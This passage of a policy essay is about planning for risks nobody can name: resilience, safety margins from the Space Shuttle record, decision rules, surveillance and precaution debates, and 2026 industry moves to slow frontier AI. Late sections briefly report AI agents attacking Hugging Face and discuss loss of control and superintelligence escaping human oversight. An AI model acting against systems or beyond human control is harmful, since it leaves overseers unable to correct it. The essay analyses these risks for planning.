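The European Union has moved some way in that direction. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing such a model in Europe or making a major update, a signatory must follow what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a structured approach to identifying risks. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.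 It must also consider other serious risks its model might pose, taking account of past incidents and near misses, and develop scenarios for each risk it identifies.

The Code therefore goes further than a fixed list. It also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, but only as part of evaluating risks that the developer has already identified. A company could meet this requirement by testing its model imaginatively for new kinds of cyber-attack, and never look for a danger unrelated to the risks it has already identified. The Code's effect will depend on how seriously companies take the duty to consider other risks, and on whether the EU's AI Office questions a list that contains only the four risks the Code names.

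Since the review, Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework (December 2025) and replaced its main policy (February 2026), and the scores cover neither document. METR (2025) wrote a framework outline, based partly on the Code, that includes open-ended testing to discover "unexpected behaviors and properties". An earlier METR framework document had a separate section on exploratory testing, with a further step for integrating the findings. That step would let a tester who found something strange get it onto the list of risks the company tracks.

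## What can planners do about risks they cannot name?

Planners who cannot name a danger can still limit the damage it would do. They can keep spare capacity, avoid depending on a single system, prefer decisions they can reverse, release new technology in stages, and leave a margin for error in their safety calculations. Spaceflight provides some measured evidence of how large that margin should be. The case for the other measures rests mostly on reasoning. People who accept it still disagree about whether governments should also restrict technologies before anyone knows what harm they might do.

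### Measures that need no named hazard

Resilience is the capacity to absorb, contain and recover from harm, whatever its cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes its account of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm before it occurs, and liability makes somebody pay afterwards. Resilience combines elements of both approaches, because people prepare in advance for harm they expect to occur anyway.

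Spare capacity is the simplest example of preparing for risks no one can name. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 beds and normally fills 950. If 200 extra patients arrive, 150 will have no bed, whether the cause is a virus, a chemical leak or a collapsed building. A group that normally fills 850 would be short of only 50. Managers can work this out without predicting the emergency, but they have to pay for 100 more empty beds in every ordinary year, so the beds are an obvious target for cuts. The plan also assumes that the emergency won't make the nurses ill too, since beds are of little use without them.

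Using different systems limits how far one fault can spread. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the worms, or self-copying malicious programs, that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many computers ran the same software. Suppose a country runs its benefits payments on one system, which has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If each of three regions used a different system with the same 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one region would lose its payments would rise to 14%. But suppose also that a failure in two regions does four times as much harm as a failure in one, and that a national failure does nine times as much because no neighbouring office can step in. The expected harm would then fall by nearly two-thirds. These figures hold only if the three systems fail independently, and AI models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

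A reversible decision lets planners undo a mistake they did not foresee. Suppose a tax office replaces its old software with an AI system, and could keep the old software running for three years at a total cost of £6 million. A hidden fault in the new system would cost £200 million without the old software and £20 million with it. Keeping the old software is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 3.3%, even if officials don't know what the fault would be, as long as they have staff who can still operate the old software.

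Some decisions cannot be reversed. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies classify each use of AI partly by whether they could reverse its errors. No court can give back a year in prison the way a tax office can refund an overpayment with interest.

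Staged release exposes a few people to a new system before everyone else. If a flaw seriously harms 1 in every 1,000 users, releasing the system to a million people would harm about 1,000 of them. A first release to 5,000 people would harm about five. There is a 99% chance that it would harm at least one, which would give the developer a reason to stop. A flaw that harms one user in a million would almost certainly go unnoticed at this stage, and so would any harm that takes years to appear, such as officials losing their skills.

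A trial in real conditions can find failures that laboratory tests miss, as in a medical case that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The company Epic built software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. A trial in a few hospitals could have revealed the failure even if nobody had suspected the cause.

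### What the flight record says about safety margins

Engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. They can leave a similar margin for risk by requiring the calculated chance of an accident to be well below the highest chance they would tolerate. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, points out that space projects routinely need reserves of money, time and weight. NASA had not required a similar margin for calculated risk, which amounts to assuming that whatever the analysts missed is small.

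We can check that assumption against the Space Shuttle's record. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, aboard Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

| Date of estimate | Estimated chance of losing the crew on one flight | Losses this implies in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 1983 | about 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
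| 2003–2010 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| **Flight record** | **2 in 135, or about 1 in 68** | **2** |

The 1982 estimate relied on engineers' judgment. Even at the top of its range, the chance of losing two or more crews would have been under 1%. A year later another analyst relied more on past failure data and reached a much higher figure, which was too pessimistic about the programme as a whole. The last set of estimates fits well partly because the analysts already knew about both accidents.

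Engineers kept changing the Shuttle, so its risk changed from flight to flight. Analysts later used the most complete risk model to estimate the risk of each launch, and put it at 1 in 12 for the first. Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what the two accidents had revealed. They concluded that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found, and that by the 87th flight the ratio was still about three.

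These ratios come from a model, not from accident counts. If each of the first 24 flights had carried a 1 in 12 risk, there was only a 12% chance that all of them would return safely, as they did. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the early danger. Neither accident was strictly an unknown unknown. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and that foam falling from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but a run of successful flights had made them overconfident. The ratios therefore measure all the risks that assessors missed or underrated, not only the wholly unforeseen ones.

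Other machines show a similar pattern. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 families of rocket that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of their early launches failed, compared with 7% of all their launches up to 1999. In nuclear power, a large American study in 1975 estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, or about one every 5,000 years of operation. Two of them, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved poor instruments and operators' errors that the study had not covered. Three accidents are too few for a precise comparison, but if the study's estimate had been right for reactors everywhere, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%.

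Benjamin and colleagues turn this history into rules of thumb. For a new and complex system built in a hurry, with a rigid management hierarchy and as much concern for cost as for safety, they suggest assuming that the missed risk is about four times the calculated one. The total is then five times the calculated risk, so designers who can tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of disaster must show a calculated chance below 1 in 500. For a careful project based on familiar technology, the suggested missed risk is about equal to the calculated one, while under extreme time pressure it could be nine times the calculated one. After about 125 flights, designers need no allowance for missed risk, provided the failure rate has levelled off. In the programmes studied, the total risk halved roughly every 40 flights, as failures exposed faults and engineers removed them.

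AI developers cannot simply apply the factor of four, because the rules assume a full risk assessment checked against long experience of similar systems, and AI has neither. Improving a system through use also requires surviving its failures, which is possible with rockets but not with an existential catastrophe. The history still gives developers a reason to distrust an early estimate that leaves no margin, especially when they are working fast on something new.

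Safety margins can influence decisions even when nobody can calculate them exactly. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that NASA's safety panel concluded the planned Artemis III Moon mission could not go ahead with "appropriate margins of safety". Two days after the panel's report, NASA announced major changes to the programme, although NASA's administrator suggested the timing was a coincidence.

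### Choosing between special and general defences

All these measures cost money that a government could spend on dangers it can name. Suppose it can afford either a specialised defence against one named threat or general capacity that helps a little against anything. Suppose also that one threat will come, either the named one or an unlisted one. The table shows what the country would lose in each case.

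| | Loss if the named threat comes | Loss if an unlisted threat comes | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised defence | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| General capacity | 30 | 40 | 20 |

Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. If the named threat comes, planners who chose general capacity lose 30 when they would have lost 10 with the specialised defence, a regret of 20. If an unlisted threat comes, planners who chose the specialised defence lose 100 when they would have lost 40 with general capacity, a regret of 60. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest, which here is general capacity. The rule appeals to planners who have no probabilities for the threats because it doesn't require any.

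A planner who minimises expected loss needs to estimate the chance *p* that the threat will be unlisted. The expected loss is 10 + 90*p* with the specialised defence and 30 + 10*p* with general capacity, so general capacity is better only if *p* is above 25%. The two rules can therefore lead to different choices, and a planner who thinks there is a 10% chance of an unlisted threat has good reason to buy the specialised defence.

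Both rules use losses of 100 for the specialised defence and 40 for general capacity against a threat that nobody can describe, and the choice depends heavily on these numbers. If general capacity lost 90 against the unlisted threat, the worst regret would be 10 for the specialised defence and still 20 for general capacity, so minimax regret would select the specialised defence instead. The planner can use this rule without guessing how likely the unknown threat is, but still has to guess how bad it would be and how well general measures would work against it.

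Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, is a partial answer. Analysts run a plan through a computer model thousands of times, varying every uncertain number. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, amend it, and repeat until it does acceptably well across a wide range of conditions, even if it is not the best in any of them.

In the example, the analysts would vary both *p* and the loss from an unlisted threat under general capacity. If that loss is 40, general capacity has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 25%. The threshold rises to 40% if the loss is 70, and to 67% if it is 90. The choice therefore depends on both how common unlisted threats are and how well general capacity works against them. The government can learn something about how well it works by running drills in which the emergency services don't know the scenario beforehand.

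The method works better with wrong numbers than with missing factors, because the computer varies only what somebody has put into the model. A thousand runs of a nuclear war model in 1975 would have varied the amount of dust but left out the smoke that could cause a nuclear winter. Analysts can reduce this problem by modelling failures without specifying their causes, such as a month without electricity or a harvest that fails on three continents at once. A planner who had prepared for a failed harvest would have been better off in a nuclear winter, even without having thought of one.

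Xavier applies a simpler version of this idea to AI. He asks public bodies to adopt rules that would stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current pace or speeds up. He based the framework on existing research and official reports and did not test it.

### Preparing for harm or restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic AI risks. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think its dangers are very hard to identify before people use it. They therefore favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own expectations are wrong, such as expert staff in government, warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a free press. They also favour open competition in AI, with many companies and regulators, but warn that this could make a superintelligent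 system harder to control if one appears.

They oppose non-proliferation, meaning policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so the restrictions would have to keep getting harsher. If restrictions left only a few models in use, many services would share the same flaws, and only researchers at a few companies could study them. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared when someone leaked or stole a model.

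The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) restates Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. It points out that limits on nuclear weapons rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can delay access by months at most. They accept that defenders could use those months to prepare. They offer the defence against early internet worms as a model. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and fixed faults faster, and governments did not ration computers. The change was not painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a time.

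Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to act together for years, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fair.

Some of the measures they call resilience are defences against known dangers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to build a biological weapon but does nothing about an unknown danger in another field. Their argument against relying on a single barrier applies more directly to unknown dangers, because a barrier designed for one danger may not stop another. This argument also has some appeal for people who reject their view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes their comparison of AI with past inventions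 but says that their policy conclusions may be correct, because countries must not slow their defences while attackers improve.

### Bostrom's case for policing and world governance

Bostrom (2019) doubts that such measures would be enough against every black ball in his urn of inventions. He supposes that somebody has discovered how to destroy a city with common household materials, and goes through the possible responses:

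- Governments could suppress the information, but somebody else might rediscover it.
- They could restrict the materials, but people would already have them at home.
- They could threaten harsh punishment, but some people would not care.
- They could assess the risk more carefully, but that helps only if it leads to some other measure.

Persuading people to be less destructive would not help much either. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because a new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. Going from 8,000 attackers to 4,000 would save civilisation only if 8,000 were enough to destroy it and 4,000 were not, which is true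 in only a narrow range of cases.

Bostrom concludes that only two capacities would provide general protection: policing good enough to stop anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when each would gain by refusing. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck that continuously transmits video and sound. Software flags suspicious activity to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's annual output.

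Bostrom does not claim that the world should do this. In the paper he says almost nothing about the disadvantages, which he calls serious and well known, and he leaves the overall judgment to others.

Liberal critics have supplied some of the counterarguments. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we may not have to assume technology will keep developing. Others answer that many dangerous inventions have technical remedies that require no surveillance. Cheap vaccines and better masks, for example, would protect people from an engineered disease whoever released it. The gravest worry is that a government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. If total surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 5% to 1% but brought a 5% chance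 of permanent tyranny, it would leave humanity in more danger.

The system would also produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 innocent people each day, monitoring 8 billion people would produce 800,000 false alarms a day. Even if all 8,000 real attackers set it off on the same day, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. Bostrom's human officers would have to sort through them, and each mistake could lead to a visit from the police.

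Surveillance is also particularly weak against unknown unknowns, because the software and the officers can only spot a dangerous act if people already know what one looks like. In Bostrom's example, somebody has already made the discovery and the news has spread. Before that, the inventor would look like anyone else with a few batteries and a piece of glass. Such policing is therefore a way to respond quickly once people have recognised a danger. Bostrom argues for building it beforehand because there might be no time afterwards.

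### Precaution and keeping options open

A simpler way to deal with unknown dangers is the strict precautionary principle, which forbids a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject this principle because every important invention carries some risk, so it would forbid all of them, and because a ban may do more harm than it prevents. They blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for air pollution that probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They have few objections to the European Union's milder version, which weighs the consequences of acting against those of not acting.

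Some scholars defend strict precaution only where the harm could be as bad as extinction, since no finite benefit could outweigh that. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so its possible benefits are as hard to bound as its harms. They prefer to start from the record of past technologies, which have usually done more good than harm. But that record is weak evidence about the rare technology that could end civilisation.

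Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose an alternative, radical optionality, in which governments regulate lightly now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. AI companies would report on their models to a government office and publish information that is less sensitive, outside auditors would check them, and the law would protect employees who gave warnings. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this would take, that governments will eventually have to oversee such a technology, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

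Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can change quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required a new bill, while an agency could have revised its own definition much faster. Winter and Bullock admit that this approach gives unelected officials more power over an important technology, and they suggest limiting its scope and having elected politicians supervise it.

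Adaptive regulation applies the same thinking to rules already in force. Xavier proposes that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months, looking at accidents, near misses and changes in what the systems can do. He also proposes "if-then" triggers, which tighten controls automatically when a stated condition occurs. Most triggers are tied to a danger identified in advance, such as a model reaching a certain level of skill at hacking. A trigger for unlisted dangers would have to depend on what officials don't understand. For example, an agency could stop extending a system to new offices whenever a serious failure remained unexplained after 30 days.

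Radical optionality is easier to accept than strict precaution or total surveillance because it commits governments to so little. This is also its main weakness, since a government can use preparation as an excuse for delay, and an option is useless if nobody uses it in time. Winter and Bullock claim that governments should spend almost any amount on it, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. The same reasoning would support almost any other programme with a small chance of improving the transition to advanced AI. Governments can't fund all of these without limit, so they would still need some way to compare them.

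### Costs and limits of general preparation

Precautions can themselves cause unforeseen harm. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. Much more debris then struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the chance of losing the crew by about 80%. Nobody had expected the directive to make flights more dangerous. Banning a technology can also deprive people of benefits that no one has thought of, as a ban on early computers would have done.

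Planners can still have reason to prefer one measure to another, because the unknown effects don't necessarily cancel out. Empty hospital beds cost money but forbid nothing, so they are unlikely to prevent an invention. A ban might prevent one, and the longer it lasts, the greater the loss may be. In favor of restrictions, people can usually get a delayed benefit later, except those who die waiting for it, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. Planners should therefore require less evidence for general preparation than for a ban, and less for a temporary pause than for a permanent ban.

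A finance minister may still ask why anyone should pay for protection against unknown risks while people are dying from known ones. Known risks are usually easier to deal with because engineers can test whether a remedy works. Where a cheap, proven remedy exists, it should normally come first. For example, British planners could have bought more protection against coronaviruses before 2020 without having to plan for unknown risks.

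But some remedies for known risks also protect against unlisted ones, because they aren't limited to one sequence of events. After foam destroyed Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit so that astronauts could find and repair damage. The photographs would also show holes made by tiny meteoroids and space debris, which are among the greatest dangers to any spacecraft in orbit. After Three Mile Island, engineers redesigned control rooms to give operators clearer information, which helps in many kinds of accident.

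The size of the missed risk affects which remedy is better. Suppose a system has a calculated risk of 5 units and, following Benjamin and colleagues' factor of four, a missed risk of 20. A narrow remedy removes 2 units of the calculated risk. A broader one removes only 1 unit of the calculated risk but also a tenth of the missed risk, for a total of 3 units, so it is better. If the missed risk were only 5 units, the broader remedy would remove 1.5 units in total, and the narrow one would be better.

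General preparation may fail completely against an extreme threat. If the unlisted threat in the earlier table would cause a loss of 1,000 whichever defence the government had bought, general capacity would never be the better choice. Resilience requires survivors, and usually help from a place that escaped the damage.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for instructions simple and cheap enough to follow that a small group could use them to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today but thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under present institutions. Whether a discovery is ruinous often depends on which defenses already exist. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a working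 shield is in place. Vaccines, air filters and food reserves could therefore turn some future catastrophes into ordinary emergencies, including some that nobody has imagined.

Nielsen also considers recipes that no defence could stop, such as a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds that example implausible, but thinks an easily made machine or organism that copies itself without limit is a more realistic worry. The only protection would probably be to stop the research before it produced such a recipe, and people can do that only if they have some idea what the research might lead to.

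Bostrom faces the same difficulty with his proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He admits that it makes no sense if the effects of each invention are a complete surprise, and suggests imagining that there are some hints beforehand. Sometimes the hints are clear. For example, he advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, and to think twice before speeding up the development of machines that make DNA. Slowing all AI development would require less knowledge of which inventions were dangerous, but it would also delay the protective ones.

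## Can planners leave later surprises to better, AI-assisted institutions?

Planners can leave some later surprises to institutions with better AI, but some dangers may appear before that AI is available, and officials may not use it even when they have it. Whether this approach works depends on how fast institutions respond compared with how fast new dangers appear. Since September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies have called for slowing AI so that safety work can keep up. By early December they had delayed some of their own work, though no law yet required them to.

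### The case for waiting

General preparation costs money now, so a planner who expects AI to become much better than people at foreseeing and solving problems has a reason to wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this argument before answering it. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has goals that conflict with human interests, it will take control and preparation for other problems won't matter. If its goals match human interests, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. On this argument, the only preparation worth making today is alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

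MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than chemists can, a chemist's search today helps only the patients who need a drug before then. Waiting seems even more reasonable for a danger from a technology that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can work on it directly.

Societies may also become better protected before the new dangers arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that richer societies seem to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. If AI makes the world much richer before it makes it much more dangerous, governments may face later surprises with bigger budgets and more caution. Ord had a similar hope when he estimated unforeseen risks at 1 in 30 rather than higher. But the protective work won't get done if every generation of planners leaves it to the next.

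The argument also assumes that people can stay in charge of a system that understands far more than they do. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's leaders warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi describes a dispute that month over "Handoverism", the charge that companies building superintelligence will end up handing power to it. Some critics accuse Anthropic of planning this, while thezvi thinks there is no plan.

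### Why some preparation cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers will come before AI that can deal with them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, it would also control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power. AI that can mislead the public may also arrive before AI that can help govern its use.

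Some opportunities will also close early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. States are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may affect how many they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

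Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. They could agree now that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Once one country has built it, that country has little reason to agree to share.

Leaving a decision for later can still require preparation now. If people want superintelligence to help them decide how to settle other star systems, they may first need to agree that nobody will launch probes in the meantime.

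These answers concern problems that people can describe. In a short passage headed "Unknown unknowns", MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their list omits technologies nobody has imagined, which might outnumber the ones it includes. They think new concepts are even harder to predict than new machines. Progress on a subject such as consciousness or ethics could change how people understand the dangers already on the list. Like Ord with his panel of 1930, they think that even a determined forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the next century's main challenges.

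They therefore recommend improving decision-making in general, which would help with many challenges, including those nobody can yet foresee. For example, governments could hire more technical experts, and developers could decide in advance what an AI system should do if a president's order seemed to conflict with the constitution. Governments could also agree on a trigger for emergency planning, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because each advance might otherwise look too small to justify acting.

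This is a sound argument for general competence, but nobody has measured how much such competence would help with unimagined dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that society might ignore an important AI discovery because of inertia, vested interests or distrust of AI persuasion. An institution could therefore be slow to act on a new danger even with excellent information about it.

### A queue of hazards

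An institution can get faster at dealing with hazards and still fall behind, as a simple queue shows. The average number of hazards awaiting a response equals the number arriving each year multiplied by the average time, in years, it takes to deal with one.

| | New hazards per year | Average response time | Hazards open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 years | 6 |
| Arrivals rise tenfold, response time halves | 20 | 1.5 years | 30 |
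| Arrivals rise tenfold, response time falls tenfold | 20 | 0.3 years | 6 |

In the second row, officials deal with each hazard twice as fast as before, but five times as many hazards are open at once. If each open hazard had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the annual risk would rise from about 0.6% to about 3%. To keep the number of open hazards at six, officials would have to cut the average response time from three years to about 16 weeks.

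The calculation gives a long-run average, and it works only if the institution eventually deals with as many hazards as arrive. An institution that could deal with only 12 hazards a year while 20 arrived would fall another eight behind every year. The calculation also counts minor and deadly hazards equally.

The response time has to include the time before anyone notices the hazard, which for nuclear winter was perhaps two decades. AI might shorten this stage greatly by searching for connections between fields, but the later stages may be harder to shorten. Suppose the original three years consist of one year to notice a hazard, one to agree on a response and one to carry it out. If AI makes the first and last stages ten times faster but agreement still takes a year, the total is 1.2 years, and 24 hazards are open. Even if those two stages took no time, 20 would be open.

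Agreement will probably stay slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century's inventions arriving at their usual pace while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led the American government to a much riskier decision. Haste can shorten the queue by producing bad responses, and the calculation would still count those hazards as dealt with.

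### Will governments use the help?

AI can shorten response times only in offices that use it. Suppose AI could cut the response time from three years to 0.3 years, but half of the 20 hazards that arise each year go to offices that don't use it. The average response time is then 1.65 years, and 33 hazards are open at any given time, 30 of them in the offices without AI.

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. They warned that procurement rules and data privacy concerns might keep political leaders from using AI at important moments. Routine use is now common, but an unexpected danger may first reach an office that handles secret intelligence or dangerous germs. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare before an emergency by revising or waiving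 some requirements, negotiating confidentiality agreements with developers and training staff. This would save time later, but a careless waiver could put an unreliable system in an office where mistakes would do the most harm.

Officials with access to AI advice may still not trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. They might choose AI models the same way. If a system builds a track record of correct answers to questions people can check later, they may come to trust it on questions they can't check.

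Researchers could test whether a system can spot a danger nobody has described by training it only on material published before 1975, asking it about the effects of nuclear war, and checking whether it mentioned smoke. A fair test would be difficult because a single later article in the training data could reveal the answer. Passing one such test also wouldn't show how many false alarms the system would raise about the present.

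### Protective tools before dangerous ones

People who can't make government faster might be able to change the order in which AI's abilities arrive. Forethought argues that developing a protective use of AI a few months earlier could matter a great deal. Suppose AI will be able to design a dangerous virus 24 months from now, and a system that can screen DNA orders for such designs will be ready in 27 months. Finishing the screening system four months sooner would put it in place one month before AI can design the virus, instead of three months after.

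Forethought suggests that researchers can collect data for training a protective tool and write tests that measure its performance, while companies can reserve computing power for it. Designers can make the tool easy to use, and institutions can prepare to adopt it as soon as the underlying AI is good enough. One company or charity can often take these steps alone, whereas delaying a dangerous ability may require everyone's agreement. Forethought thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be making this work a focus.

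This would save more time for some tools than for others. Companies will quickly build anything profitable, so extra money might speed up a commercial tool by only weeks or months. A tool with few paying customers, such as one for verifying treaties, might arrive years sooner.

The virus example depends on knowing the danger. Nobody can build a screening system for a hazard that nobody has imagined, so for such hazards this strategy has to rely on general tools for forecasting, negotiation and checking arguments, put in place early for whatever comes next. But the AI progress that makes these tools possible may also produce the surprises, and developers of protective tools can remove only the delay between AI becoming able to do a job and people using it for that job. General tools can also do harm. Forethought warns that powerful ways to make binding commitments could lock humanity into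 choices before it knew enough to choose well.

### Does slowing AI buy useful time?

Slowing AI is meant to reduce the rate at which hazards arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in AI models' abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He believed that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

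Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with China. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

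Some action followed. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a White House accord that recommended similar steps across the industry, and US efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

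In the second essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, that more than 100 employees were joining the dozens who had already moved to safety and security work, and that Anthropic might extend the delay.

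Outsiders can't easily check such a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic's October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay believable, though it doesn't show that the time was well spent.

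Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and can't begin the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

In the queue, a one-time delay helps only if institutions use it to become faster. If the tenfold rise in hazards comes a year late but response time is still 18 months, the number of open hazards will still eventually reach 30. A lasting slowdown that held arrivals to ten a year would reduce that number to 15, but it would be 30 again if slower AI progress also kept response time at three years. Slowing AI therefore works best if officials can meanwhile install and learn to use the AI systems that already exist.

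People who support a slowdown disagree about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. An American slowdown might be enough if the remaining problems need a year or two of work, but not if they need ten.

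MacAskill and Moorhouse mention speeding up some AI research now as a very different way to gain time. If researchers found the easy improvements early, the later burst of progress might be less abrupt, and people would have longer to benefit from AI advice. The danger is that this would also bring the first hazards forward to a time when institutions are least prepared.

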